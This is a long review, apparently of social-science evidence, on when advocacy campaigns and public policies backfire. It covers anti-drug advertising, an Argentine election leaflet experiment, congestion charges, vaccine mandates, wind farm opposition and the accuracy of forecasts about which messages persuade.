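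Young people rated the advertisements from 2003 and 2004 more favourably than the earlier ones. Yet Orwin and colleagues found little evidence of benefit, and exposure in the months after the change may have led more young people to start using marijuana. Marijuana use fell between 2002 and 2004, but the evaluators found no evidence that the advertisements caused the fall.

Palmgreen and colleagues reached a different result for the same period. Their 2007 study, which Scheier and colleagues cite, found that the new advertisements lowered drug use among teenagers who strongly sought risk and excitement. Both results could be right if the advertisements deterred these teenagers but made marijuana seem more normal to everyone else.

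Young people's ratings of advertisements may be a poor guide to what they will do. The review *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* summarises a 2013 study by Alvaro of 2,993 adolescents who had watched advertisements from a campaign against cannabis. High ratings predicted less cannabis use a year later among those who had already used it, but not among the 87% who had never tried it, whom the campaign mainly aimed to keep from starting.

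In 2005 the office relaunched the campaign as Above the Influence, which presented avoiding drugs as a matter of independence and personal ambition. Scheier and colleagues surveyed 14- to 16-year-olds in 25 shopping malls and found that those who knew the campaign better had stronger anti-drug beliefs and used less marijuana. They did the survey under contract. The result may also have arisen because teenagers who already disliked drugs remembered the advertisements better.

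*Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) avoids relying on students' memory of the ads by using the amount of advertising in each of 210 media markets. In markets with more advertising, eighth-grade girls had about a third lower odds of having used marijuana in the past month, but boys and older students showed no significant difference. Slater and colleagues (2011) found that exposure to the campaign predicted less uptake of marijuana and concluded that the possible harm from the earlier version was no longer evident, according to an extract on Drug Policy Facts.

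The relaunched campaign was therefore probably harmless and may have helped a little. But the office had been pre-testing its television advertisements since 2002, so testing alone can't explain the improvement. The Food and Drug Administration also tested draft advertisements for The Real Cost, a campaign against teenage smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the campaign kept 348,398 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. Since sponsors tested both a disappointing campaign and an apparently successful one, the fact that a sponsor ran a pre-test is weak evidence about whether its campaign will do harm.

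### A leaflet that persuaded its readers

Javier Milei ran for president of Argentina in 2023 as an outsider who wanted to abolish the central bank, adopt the dollar and replace public funding of secondary schools with vouchers. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev, Maxim Mironov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya worked with a local non-profit to test two leaflets against him. One warned that his currency plan would cause devaluation and inflation, and the other warned that vouchers would damage the education system. They reported the experiment in *Political Information and Network Effects*, a 2025 working paper published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2026.

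Argentina assigns voters to polling tables by surname and publishes the results for each table. The researchers could therefore send leaflets to randomly chosen voters and measure separately how recipients and other voters in the same precinct voted. Before the first round of the election, they mailed 5,000 copies of each leaflet in the province of Salta, outside its capital, where Milei had won his highest share of the vote in the primary.

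The inflation leaflet made no difference, probably because voters had already heard the argument many times. Kellogg Insight's *When Campaigns Backfire* (2025) reports that for every 100 schools leaflets posted, Milei lost about 20 votes among recipients but gained about 30 among other voters in the same precincts. Over the whole mailing, he lost about 1,000 votes and gained about 1,500. The schools leaflet had clearly backfired, although the extra 500 votes did not matter in an election that Milei eventually won by almost three million.

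When Milei reached the runoff against Sergio Massa, Egorov and colleagues ran a repeat, registered in advance, to check whether the result was a fluke. They sent 5,000 more schools leaflets to people in the province who had not received one. Recipients moved against Milei again, though less than before, and the other voters moved towards him about as strongly as in the first round. If that shift again added 30 votes per 100 leaflets, Milei's net gain was more than 10 votes per 100 leaflets. The first mailing's effects had not faded by the runoff, and its effect on the other voters had, if anything, grown.

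The researchers think the minority of recipients who disbelieved the leaflet talked about it more than those who believed it, and persuaded others to vote for Milei. In a survey long after the election, the researchers asked people to imagine a leaflet about an invented candidate. Those asked to imagine disbelieving it said they would discuss it with more people and try harder to win votes for the candidate. The researchers expect this kind of backlash to be most common when a campaign attacks an outsider.

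The survey answers fit the explanation, but they only record what people said they would do. The size of the effect is surprising. If fewer than half the recipients disbelieved the leaflet, each person who disbelieved it must have won Milei more than 0.6 votes on average to produce 30 votes per 100 leaflets, even if many recipients threw it away unread. The 20 votes lost among recipients are also far more than campaign mail usually achieves. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in the United States, and its best estimate of the average effect was zero. The repeat makes the direction of the Argentine result fairly credible, but one province and one candidate can't show how common such a result is.

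An ordinary pre-test would have missed these other voters, and it could even have led the sponsor to pick the wrong leaflet. If the test had ranked the leaflets by their effect on recipients' votes, the sponsor would have dropped the harmless inflation leaflet and sent out the schools leaflet, which helped Milei.

### What an ordinary pre-test can detect

A typical pre-test, like the experiments on single messages, shows people the message once, with no opponents responding. It can still reveal that viewers themselves are moving the wrong way if the sponsor tests enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of one percentage point from 50% support, a test needs about 39,000 people in each group. With 600 per group, roughly the group size in the large anti-drug test, it can reliably detect only a loss of about eight points or more.

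Most of the messages a test flags may also be harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 advertisements do harm, which is within the 1% to 7% range estimated earlier for single messages. A test that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest will flag about 24 harmful and 24 harmless advertisements, so about half of its warnings will be false alarms. With a smaller sample, the test would catch fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms. False alarms matter little when a sponsor has plenty of advertisements to choose from. Fishbein and colleagues' rule avoids the problem by accepting only advertisements shown to be better than the control. It would have excluded the eight inconclusive advertisements along with the six bad ones.

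A sponsor can also improve a pre-test cheaply by asking more questions. If the evaluators were right about why the anti-drug campaign did harm, asking students how many of their classmates used marijuana might have given a better warning than asking whether an advertisement was convincing.

| Source of harm | Example | Test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers move the wrong way | The six weak anti-drug advertisements | A large randomised pre-test with a control group |
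| People outside the audience react | The schools leaflet in Salta | A trial that randomises whole areas and leaves some of them without the campaign |
| Repetition | Possibly the national anti-drug campaign | A trial lasting months |
| Opponents reply | The parodies of Nevada's nuclear advertisements | A pre-test that also shows people the likely reply |
| Later news | The Yucca Mountain earthquake | None before launch |

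A campaign can expose people to its advertising far more often than a pre-test does. The students in the pre-test saw six advertisements, while the anti-drug campaign bought enough advertising to show each young person an average of 2.5 a week for 58 months, or about 630 in all.

Opponents' replies are easier to simulate. A sponsor can show some participants the advertisement alone, others the advertisement with a hostile news story or a parody, and a third group neither. Vandeweerdt's experiment with real newspaper coverage of climate protests used a similar idea, but only after the protests had happened. To test before launch, the sponsor has to guess what the reply will be. Nevada's nuclear industry might have foreseen a parody of its sportscaster, but it is unlikely to have tested its advertisements alongside its own leaked strategy.

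### Trials in whole areas

A trial that randomises whole towns measures a campaign's total effect, including spillover. Sending the message to only some people in the chosen towns, as in Salta, also separates the direct effect from the spillover. The comparison towns must be far enough away that the campaign does not reach them through friends or local news.

A staged launch applies the same idea to a campaign meant to cover the whole country. The sponsor launches in one area after another, in random order, and uses the areas still waiting as the control group. If the early areas do worse than the waiting ones, the sponsor can stop before the rest get the campaign.

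Palmgreen and colleagues had tried something close to this with anti-marijuana advertisements in two American counties in 1997 and 1998. They ran the advertisements at different times in each county and interviewed new samples of teenagers every month. Psychiatric News' *Teen Marijuana Users Respond To PSAs, Study Shows* reports that, among teenagers who seek out intense experiences, the share using marijuana fell by an estimated 27% in one county and 38% in the other. Two counties are too few to rule out local causes, but the staggered timing makes it less likely that something else caused both falls.

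The national anti-drug campaign began with a partial version of such a trial. In the first half of 1998 it ran in 12 cities, and surveys compared them with cities that did not get it. The Office of National Drug Control Policy reported that awareness of the four advertisements in the survey of younger students rose by 11 to 26 percentage points more in the cities with the campaign. But awareness of an advertisement does not show whether it reduces drug use, and the comparison ended when the campaign went national that July. If the office had kept the campaign out of some areas for two or three years and tracked marijuana use, it could have settled much of the later dispute about harm.

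Other campaigns can spoil a trial too. Slater and colleagues were testing their local campaign, Be Under Your Own Influence, in 20 American communities when a similar national campaign, Above the Influence, began. The local campaign had worked in an earlier trial, but its effect was weaker this time. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that the national advertisements had also reached the comparison communities.

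Area-wide trials are worst at detecting harm from national opponents, who have little reason to fight a pilot in a few towns. If Monsanto had first advertised in three English counties, local newspapers would have shown how residents responded, but perhaps nobody would have complained to the Advertising Standards Authority. A government can also test a policy locally, such as a congestion charge in one city, but the parties and newspapers that would fight a national heating law may ignore a trial in a single town.

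## Which early signs separated harmful campaigns from harmless ones?

Few sponsors can test a campaign by running it in only half of a country's towns, so most have to judge the risk from what they can see beforehand. A warning sign helps them predict harm only if it is less common among harmless campaigns. Accounts of failed campaigns suggest many signs, such as a sponsor people didn't trust or opponents who were already organised, but the writers seldom check how common these were among harmless campaigns.

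### Seven signs in fifteen cases

The table below sorts fifteen campaigns and policies into three groups. Four probably did harm, namely the schools leaflet in Salta, Germany's heating law, the Last Generation's road blockades and Merck's lobbying. The blockades probably made the climate movement less popular, and the lobbying probably set back the push for HPV vaccine requirements. Only the leaflet's harm was found by comparison with a control group. The harm is disputed for Monsanto's advertisements, the Nevada Initiative, the American anti-drug campaign, Just Stop Oil and American COVID-19 mandates.

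Six others probably left their cause no worse off, though some hurt their sponsors. These are France's childhood vaccine mandate and its COVID-19 health pass, the congestion charges in Stockholm and New York, Ontario's wind power law and the American rulings for same-sex marriage in 2013. Under New York's charge, the newest of the six, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours since 5 January 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025).

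| Sign | When it was visible | Probably harmful (4) | Disputed (5) | Probably harmless (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust in the sponsor | Before launch, in surveys | Merck | Monsanto, Nevada | French childhood mandate, French health pass, Stockholm |
| A hidden plan that could leak | Before launch, but only to insiders | Merck, heating law | Monsanto, Nevada | Stockholm |
| Costs falling on an identifiable group | Before launch | Merck, heating law, Last Generation | Nevada, Just Stop Oil, COVID-19 mandates | French childhood mandate, French health pass, Stockholm, New York, Ontario |
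| An organised opponent ready to act | Before launch | Merck, heating law, Salta leaflet | Monsanto, Nevada, Just Stop Oil, COVID-19 mandates | All six |
| An issue already tied to party | Before launch | Heating law, Salta leaflet | COVID-19 mandates | Stockholm, same-sex marriage |
| A test in which some people or messages went the wrong way | Usually before launch; later for the anti-drug campaign | None | Anti-drug campaign, COVID-19 mandates | French childhood mandate, French health pass |
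| Coverage about the campaigners and not the demand | Weeks to more than a year after launch | Merck, Last Generation | Nevada, Just Stop Oil | None |

Counting the signs doesn't help separate harmful campaigns from harmless ones. The probably harmful cases had 3.3 of the seven signs on average, and both other groups had 3.2. The Salta leaflet, the only measured backfire, had two, which almost any election leaflet would also have. Stockholm's charge had five. Another judge might score several entries differently, but it would take many changes to produce a clear gap between the groups.

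### The backlashes that did not come

Stockholm's congestion charge looked like a disaster before it began. Ahead of the 2002 election, the Conservatives accused the Social Democrats of secretly planning road tolls, and the Social Democratic mayor publicly promised there would be none. After the election, the Greens secured a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, reports that before the charge started, 39% of newspaper articles about it were negative and 3% were positive. The opposition suggested a referendum because it was confident of winning.

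Public opinion grew more hostile to Stockholm's congestion charge between the decision and the launch. Once the trial began, the share of positive articles rose to 42%, and 53% of voters in the city chose to keep the charge. Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects had barely changed, contrary to the view of many commentators that drivers had discovered its benefits. People in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, held much the same views as Stockholmers had held before their trial. Stockholm differed from those cities in that its people had lived with a charge.

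Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) describes the same slump before launch in other cities, which one chart labels the "Valley of Political Death". In December 2024, 29% of New York State voters supported the toll and 51% opposed it. Support rose to 33% by March 2025, with 40% opposed, and by May the same pollster found 39% in favour and 41% against. Brookings' *Despite Trump's orders, congestion pricing will win in the long run* notes that opponents had brought at least ten legal challenges before the launch. The Trump administration then tried to end the scheme, but WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reports that the uproar had largely faded after a year. A slump in support just before launch is therefore a poor warning sign for this kind of policy.

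Low trust was no better a warning sign in France, where doubts about vaccine safety had been more common than in any other country surveyed. *Extension of French vaccination mandates* (Lévy-Bruhl, Desenclos and colleagues, 2018) quotes a letter in *Science* predicting that the childhood mandate would turn hesitancy into "a more extreme anti-vaccination stance". A survey of 3,222 people just before the mandate took effect found that 64.5% agreed with it, but 56.9% thought it authoritarian and 33.8% thought it unsafe for children (*Population perception of mandatory childhood vaccination programme before its implementation, France, 2017*).

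Voluntary HPV vaccination did not decline, nor did vaccination of children born in 2017, who were too old for the mandate. Lévy-Bruhl, Fonteneau and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates* that the share of these children with a first measles, mumps and rubella dose by 14 months rose by 3.0 points, compared with 0.3 points the year before. A measles outbreak may have contributed to the rise. The share of French people who disagreed that vaccines are safe fell from 41% before the mandate to 23.7% in 2018. The researchers work for the agency that supplied evidence for the mandate, but the review *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* cites a second French study that also found higher coverage.

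France had seen the reverse in 2010, when the share of people unfavourable to vaccination jumped from under 10% to almost 40%, mainly because of the controversy over the 2009 pandemic flu vaccination campaign. So attitudes worsened sharply after a campaign that began with little opposition to vaccination, and improved after a mandate that began amid widespread distrust, though some of that improvement may have been a recovery already under way.

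Food makers feared that Vermont's labels on GM food would act as warnings, and opposition to GM food was already rising there before the labels appeared. In the three March surveys before the labels, Vermonters' average opposition was 3.74, 3.78 and then 4.01 on a five-point scale. Someone extending that trend would have expected opposition to keep rising, but after the labels appeared it was 3.47 and then 3.72. The last figure is close to the one from March 2014, and the national average was 3.19 in both March 2014 and March 2017. The labels may therefore have reversed one year's rise, or that year's survey may have been unusually high, but neither reading supports the makers' fear.

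Kolodinsky and Lusk also asked Vermonters and other Americans different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM food, while other Americans said how concerned they were about it as a health hazard. Vermont's legislature had passed the labeling law without a ballot, so neither side had campaigned to sway voters. People might have reacted differently in a state where companies and activists had just spent millions attacking each other.

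### Which signs did best

An organised opponent was ready in every harmless case, so its presence alone is almost no help in predicting harm. Burdens on an identifiable group were also slightly more common among the harmless cases than the harmful ones. Party ties appeared in half the harmful cases and a third of the harmless ones, a difference of one case.

The same-sex marriage entry is also less certain than the others. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin and colleagues list studies that found public support fell after the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in 2003, and after Massachusetts's highest court legalised gay marriage. Support rose over the following years, so those dips do not meet their definition of backlash, which requires an enduring shift. But the dips would still have mattered to a campaign trying to win a referendum in 2004.

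A hidden plan was a somewhat better warning sign, appearing in two of the four harmful cases and one of the six harmless ones. It is easy to check for, since a sponsor can read its own strategy document and imagine it in a newspaper. But there is little evidence that leaks cause the harm. Nevada's nuclear industry had an embarrassing leak of its plan, and total opposition to the repository did not rise.

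Coverage about the campaigners is the only sign that appeared in some harmful cases and no harmless ones. It appeared in two of the ten cases, and two cases picked at random would both be harmful about 13% of the time. There were seven signs, so the chance that at least one would fit this pattern by luck is higher. The harmless cases are also all laws, official charges and court rulings, which gave journalists less reason to write about campaigners, so the sign may only distinguish activists and companies from governments. It also comes late, since most articles about Just Stop Oil in its first month still quoted activists. When British readers in Vandeweerdt's study saw real coverage of disruptive protests, they identified less as environmentalists but did not turn against climate policy, so the sign may predict harm to a movement's image but not to its demand.

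Adverse test results were absent from the harmful group because, as far as anyone knows, nobody ran such tests in those four cases.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, in some cases falsely. When he asked how likely each outcome would have seemed beforehand, people rated the one they had been told about as more likely than other readers did. They also thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant.

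Knowing how a campaign ended can change which early signs seem important. If four in every hundred Stockholm voters had switched sides in the referendum, the charge would have lost, and histories of it would describe the mayor's broken promise and the hostile press as obvious warnings. *Marketing Week*'s prediction that advertising could create new fears about GM food looks prescient now, while activists' fear that Monsanto was about to win is easier to forget.

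Choosing cases because they failed causes a separate problem, even if everyone remembers perfectly. Someone who studied only the four harmful cases would find organised opponents in three and might conclude that such opponents are dangerous, without checking whether harmless campaigns faced them as often. In a 2012 book on American energy projects, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet avoided this by choosing 20 communities where developers had proposed risky projects, whether or not anyone had protested. They found very little organised opposition overall.

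The harmless cases in the table have the opposite bias. They are well known because people feared a backlash, partly because the signs were there. Thousands of ordinary campaigns, such as those for blood donation or seat belts, probably had few of the signs and did no harm. If so, the signs may be better at separating worrying campaigns from ordinary ones than at showing which of the worrying campaigns will do harm. Testing that would require a list of campaigns compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

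### Which wind farms meet opposition

The closest thing to such a list covers wind farms. In *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023) matched 1,184 projects in the United States and 231 in Canada, dating from 2000 to 2016, to almost 36,000 newspaper articles. Two trained students coded each article for protests, lawsuits, attempts to block the project through legislation or permits, and hostile letters to the editor, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers counted a project as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition to it, which was true of 17% of American projects and 18% of Canadian ones.

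The researchers compared the two sets of projects and used regression to estimate how much each characteristic changed the chance of opposition.

| Characteristic | Projects with opposition | Projects without |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, US | 110 MW | 70 MW |
| White share of local population, US | 89% | 81% |
| Hispanic share of local population, US | 6% | 13% |
| Some community ownership, US | 19% | 28% |
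| Republican vote share, US | 68% | 67% |
| Capacity, Canada | 80 MW | 44 MW |
| Median household income, Canada | $73,000 | $67,000 |
| Liberal vote share, Canada | 35% | 42% |

Wind projects in the American Northeast were about 19 percentage points more likely to meet opposition than those in the Midwest, and projects in Ontario were about 26 points more likely than those in Atlantic Canada. Party was associated with opposition in Canada, where the Liberals were responsible for Ontario's wind law, but not in the United States. The protests were small, with a median of 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that other experts disagree about the significance of the findings on race.

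Stokes and colleagues do not report testing these predictors on projects other than the ones they used to find them. The closest they came was adding 25 opposed projects from a Columbia University report, nearly all of which had been cancelled. These projects fitted the pattern, with an average capacity of nearly 200 MW in areas that were 95% White. But the Columbia report listed only opposed projects, so it could not show how often projects with the same characteristics face no opposition.

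The American data also overrepresent projects that were close to completion, so they miss proposals that died early. That may be one reason an earlier study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western states, which Stokes and colleagues cite, found opposition to 36% of them. Stokes and colleagues also measured opposition, and many of the opposed wind farms got built. A forecaster could use the results to guess where a developer will face lawsuits, but not whether those lawsuits will leave wind power worse off.

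### Predictions checked on new data

*Identifying and validating the strongest predictors of informed energy policy support* tested its predictors on new data, but it studied support for policies rather than harm from campaigns. It used machine learning to find what best predicted whether informed citizens would support an energy policy, then checked the results against a Swiss referendum on renewable energy and other climate policies in six European countries. The strongest predictors were people's feelings about the policy, their beliefs about its effects on society and the environment, whether they thought it was fair, and whether they thought support for it was growing. These predicted support in the referendum with high accuracy.

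That is a real test, and a government could ask all four questions before announcing a policy. But people's feelings about a policy are very close to their support for it, so the accuracy is less surprising than it sounds. The study also predicts support rather than votes, and the two can differ. In Milan, owners of banned cars backed climate targets as much as other drivers did but still voted for the Lega.

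Nobody seems to have tested a set of warning signs for backfiring on campaigns that weren't used to choose the signs. Two British studies look at planning decisions instead. Roddis, Carver and colleagues, in *The role of community acceptance in planning outcomes*, found 12 measures of community acceptance that were significantly correlated with decisions on wind and solar farms. Harper, Anderson and colleagues, in *Onshore wind and the likelihood of planning acceptance*, modelled approval of wind projects partly from local demographics. But a planning refusal stops a single project, which is a much narrower harm than a backfire.

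### What a flag is worth

Even a sign that passed such a test would, like a pre-test, produce many false alarms if few campaigns backfire. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of campaigns backfire, and that the sign appears in 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Of 1,000 campaigns, 50 would backfire, and 40 of those would show the sign. Of the other 950, 285 would show it too. About 12% of the 325 campaigns with the sign would therefore backfire.

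If a share r of campaigns backfire, and a sign appears in a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the chance that a campaign with the sign backfires is rs / (rs + (1 − r)f). Raising r to 20% changes this chance a great deal, even if s and f stay the same.

| Per 1,000 invented campaigns | 5% backfire | 20% backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful campaigns flagged | 40 of 50 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless campaigns flagged | 285 of 950 | 240 of 800 |
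| Share of flagged campaigns that backfire | 12% | 40% |
| Share of unflagged campaigns that backfire | 1.5% | 6.7% |

In the Canadian wind data, a project's location in Ontario was a sign very like this one. The province had 78% of the opposed projects and, by calculation from the published shares, about 30% of the unopposed ones. Since 18% of all Canadian projects met opposition, a forecaster who flagged every Ontario project would have been right in about 37% of cases. But the forecaster would have needed to know in advance to watch Ontario, and the flag would have been useless in Texas.

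If 5% of campaigns backfire, a sign would have to be 19 times as common among harmful campaigns as among harmless ones for a flagged campaign to be as likely to backfire as not. The invented sign is about 2.7 times as common, and a hidden plan was three times as common in the table, though that figure is based on a handful of cases. Combining signs helps only if they provide separate information. Two independent signs as good as the invented one would raise the chance of backfiring to about 27%, but real signs overlap, because a distrusted sponsor tends to attract organised opponents.

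Cancelling every flagged campaign at the 5% base rate would prevent 40 backfires but also stop 285 harmless campaigns, some of which would have done good. Flagged campaigns are still about eight times as likely to backfire as unflagged ones, which is a good reason to fund whole-area trials of them first.

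## Have forecasters predicted which campaigns would backfire?

A list of signs leaves out most of what an informed person knows about a campaign, so human judgement might do better. Researchers can check that judgement with scored forecasts, in which people commit to a number or a probability before the result exists and the error is measured afterwards. Most of the predictions of harm in earlier sections were too vague to score. *Marketing Week* warned that advertising might create new fears about GM food, and French doctors warned that compulsion could deepen distrust of vaccines, but neither gave a size, a date or a probability.

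Scored forecasts of experimental results are now common. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) found 104 papers since 2015 that had collected such forecasts from a total of more than 41,000 forecasters. Very few of these forecasts are about campaign messages, and only one study seems to have directly compared forecasts of a boomerang effect with the messages' actual effects.

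### Sixty articles about climate change

*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025) began with real news articles about climate change from 1990 to 2020. Online participants judged how persuasive the articles would be, and the researchers kept the 60 that seemed most likely to persuade someone who rejected climate science and opposed climate action. Another 795 Americans, including climate sceptics, moderates and advocates, then predicted how the articles would move three imaginary readers, on a scale from −10 to +10. About 30 people rated each article.

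| Forecasters | Predicted effect on a sceptical reader | On a moderate reader | On an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | −0.52 | +0.35 | +1.26 |
| Moderates | −0.09 | +0.71 | +1.17 |
| Advocates | −0.04 | +0.94 | +1.42 |

All three groups expected the articles to work on people who were already concerned. Advocates expected them to leave sceptics unmoved (their predicted effect, −0.04, was statistically indistinguishable from zero). Sceptics expected the articles to clearly backfire among people like themselves.

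The researchers then recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics. Two thirds read one of the 60 articles, and the rest read about space exploration or education. Among the 935 people in the final sample, reading a climate article raised concern about climate change by 0.23 standard deviations but had no overall effect on support for climate policy, intentions to act or donations to campaign groups. The sceptics had predicted the wrong direction for concern. The advocates had forecast no effect, which was wrong for concern but about right for the other three outcomes.

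Sceptics and advocates both expected 35 of the articles to backfire. As a group, those 35 did persuade readers, about as much as the 21 articles that only the sceptics had expected to backfire. Even the strongest sceptics did not shift away from the articles' position overall, although they reported slightly more negative emotion after reading (p = 0.07). Tohidi and colleagues suggest that sceptics may judge their own side by its most outspoken members and so overestimate how stubborn it is.

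The study is a limited test of forecasting. It scales the predictions by the spread of the forecasters' answers and the results by the spread of readers' attitudes, so only the directions can be compared. Tohidi and colleagues report that the forecasts did not identify which articles worked better. But only about ten sceptics read each article, far too few to tell a good article from a poor one, and the researchers had already discarded the articles that seemed least persuasive. The forecasters were ordinary survey participants. Readers did not see which newspaper had published the article, and in real life knowing this might have put some of them off.

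### What professionals know about messages

Sponsors usually rely on professionals, and the largest test of professionals' judgement covers political messages. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 written messages from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The messages covered 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported legal marijuana. The researchers measured each message's effect in a survey experiment that randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none.

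The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. After the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how persuasive messages were, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than the public. Experience and expertise in the issue made no difference either. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

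The forecasters' poor performance may be partly due to imprecise measurement. The experiment had about 390 observations per message, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. In the archive of American election advertisements, the true effects typically differed by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. If the effects of these messages differed as little, chance would largely determine their measured ranking, and even a perfect forecaster would seem to do badly unless the scoring accounted for measurement error. That would make the professionals look worse than they are, but it gives no reason to think they know more than the public.

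In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 people to predict how seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks would affect Republicans and Democrats, compared with a baseline message. The outcomes were attitudes to masks, intentions to wear one, and signing and sharing a pledge to do so. Forecasters could predict harm, because they could answer that a message would raise, lower or not change each outcome. In the experiment, with 4,931 people, none of the seven messages reliably changed any outcome in either party.

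Forecasters overestimated the effects, mainly among Democrats. Across the 56 effects (seven messages, four outcomes and two parties), the correlation between the average forecast and the result was −0.03. Among Democrats alone it was −0.63, so the effects that forecasters expected to be larger tended to be smaller. The planned analysis did not include that correlation, and most of the differences between the measured effects are probably noise. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, but when the true effects are close to zero, the forecasters who expect the smallest effects are the most accurate. No message in this experiment backfired, so it could not test whether forecasters can predict a backfire.

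Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether experts become less optimistic after seeing a disappointing trial. They asked 280 academics, students and policy staff to forecast the effects of a programme in Pakistan in which provincial politicians recorded telephone messages for their constituents and sometimes asked them a question. The programme had no effect in either the pilot or the full trial. The forecasts were often more than five times the effects measured in the full trial.

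Participants then saw that the pilot had found no effect and could revise their forecasts. Only those who did not consider themselves experts in the subject lowered them as expected. The self-described experts may have assumed that the researchers had improved the programme after the pilot, since few people expand something that has failed. A sponsor's staff could make the same assumption about a campaign that did badly in a pre-test.

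### When forecasts are useful

Averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the results of studies before they are known. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the study's field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, which allowed the researchers to identify a group of "superforecasters".

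Evans and colleagues report that some ways of combining forecasts beat random guessing at predicting which of two policies will do better. Average forecasts can still be badly wrong about a particular result. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers handed in supposedly lost wallets and counted how many people contacted the owner. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%, so returns rose substantially with the amount of money, whereas the economists had expected a slight fall.

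*Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) may be the most relevant study for a sponsor worried about harming its cause. It compares 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 Americans, which tested ways to reduce hostility between parties and support for undemocratic practices and political violence. Academics and practitioners both forecast more accurately than the public. Practitioners were better at identifying the interventions that worked best, and academics were better at identifying the worst. A cautious sponsor might therefore show its plans to academics as well as to its own consultants. However, the worst interventions may have been useless rather than harmful, and useless interventions are easier to identify.

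A rough calculation shows how accurate forecasts would have to be for that. About 55 in 1,000 of the 2018 advertisements in the election archive did harm. The calculation assumes that a forecaster flags the 55 in every 1,000 they expect to do worst, and that forecasts and true effects both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between forecasts and true effects | Harmful advertisements among the 55 flagged |
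|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 28 |

A forecaster who does barely better than chance finds almost none of the harmful advertisements. A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual effects would be impressive for messages that all argue for the same thing. A forecaster that accurate finds a quarter of the harmful advertisements, and three quarters of the advertisements they flag are false alarms.

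### Scholars and the public on disruptive protest

The forecasts above are about single messages. The evidence on whole campaigns is mostly opinion, and the best-documented opinions are about disruptive protest. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) reports the views of 120 academics, mainly sociologists and political scientists. Of these, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes that people already know about and support, such as action on climate change, but only 30% thought so for causes that are well known but unpopular, such as opposition to vaccines. Ninety percent thought non-violent climate protests aimed at the government were at least somewhat effective.

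Social Change Lab, which helped run the survey, contrasts it with a YouGov poll in which 78% of the British public said that disruptive protests hinder their cause. But the scholars were less united than this contrast suggests. In the same survey, 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect, which the questionnaire defined as an overall negative consequence, such as lower public support or a smaller chance of new policy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said both that disruption works for causes like climate and that disruptive climate protests backfire. Social Change Lab thinks they had different protests in mind, and that some tactics help a great deal while others only do damage.

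The choice of scholars may also have influenced the result. Social Change Lab listed about 100 academics who had written papers it rated highly or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the survey on to two or three colleagues. People who study protest for a living may be more inclined to think it matters. But they know far more about past movements than the public does, so their view deserves more weight than a public poll, though less than a record of correct predictions.

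The survey and the poll can't be scored as forecasts. The scholars said how effective disruption might be in certain kinds of case, and the public said what it generally does. Neither group named a campaign, a date, a measure of success or a probability, so no later event could show that they were wrong. If Just Stop Oil had ruined support for climate policy, a scholar could have replied that it chose the wrong targets. Several scholars objected to the questions for a similar reason. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote that the problem with generalising is that context always matters.

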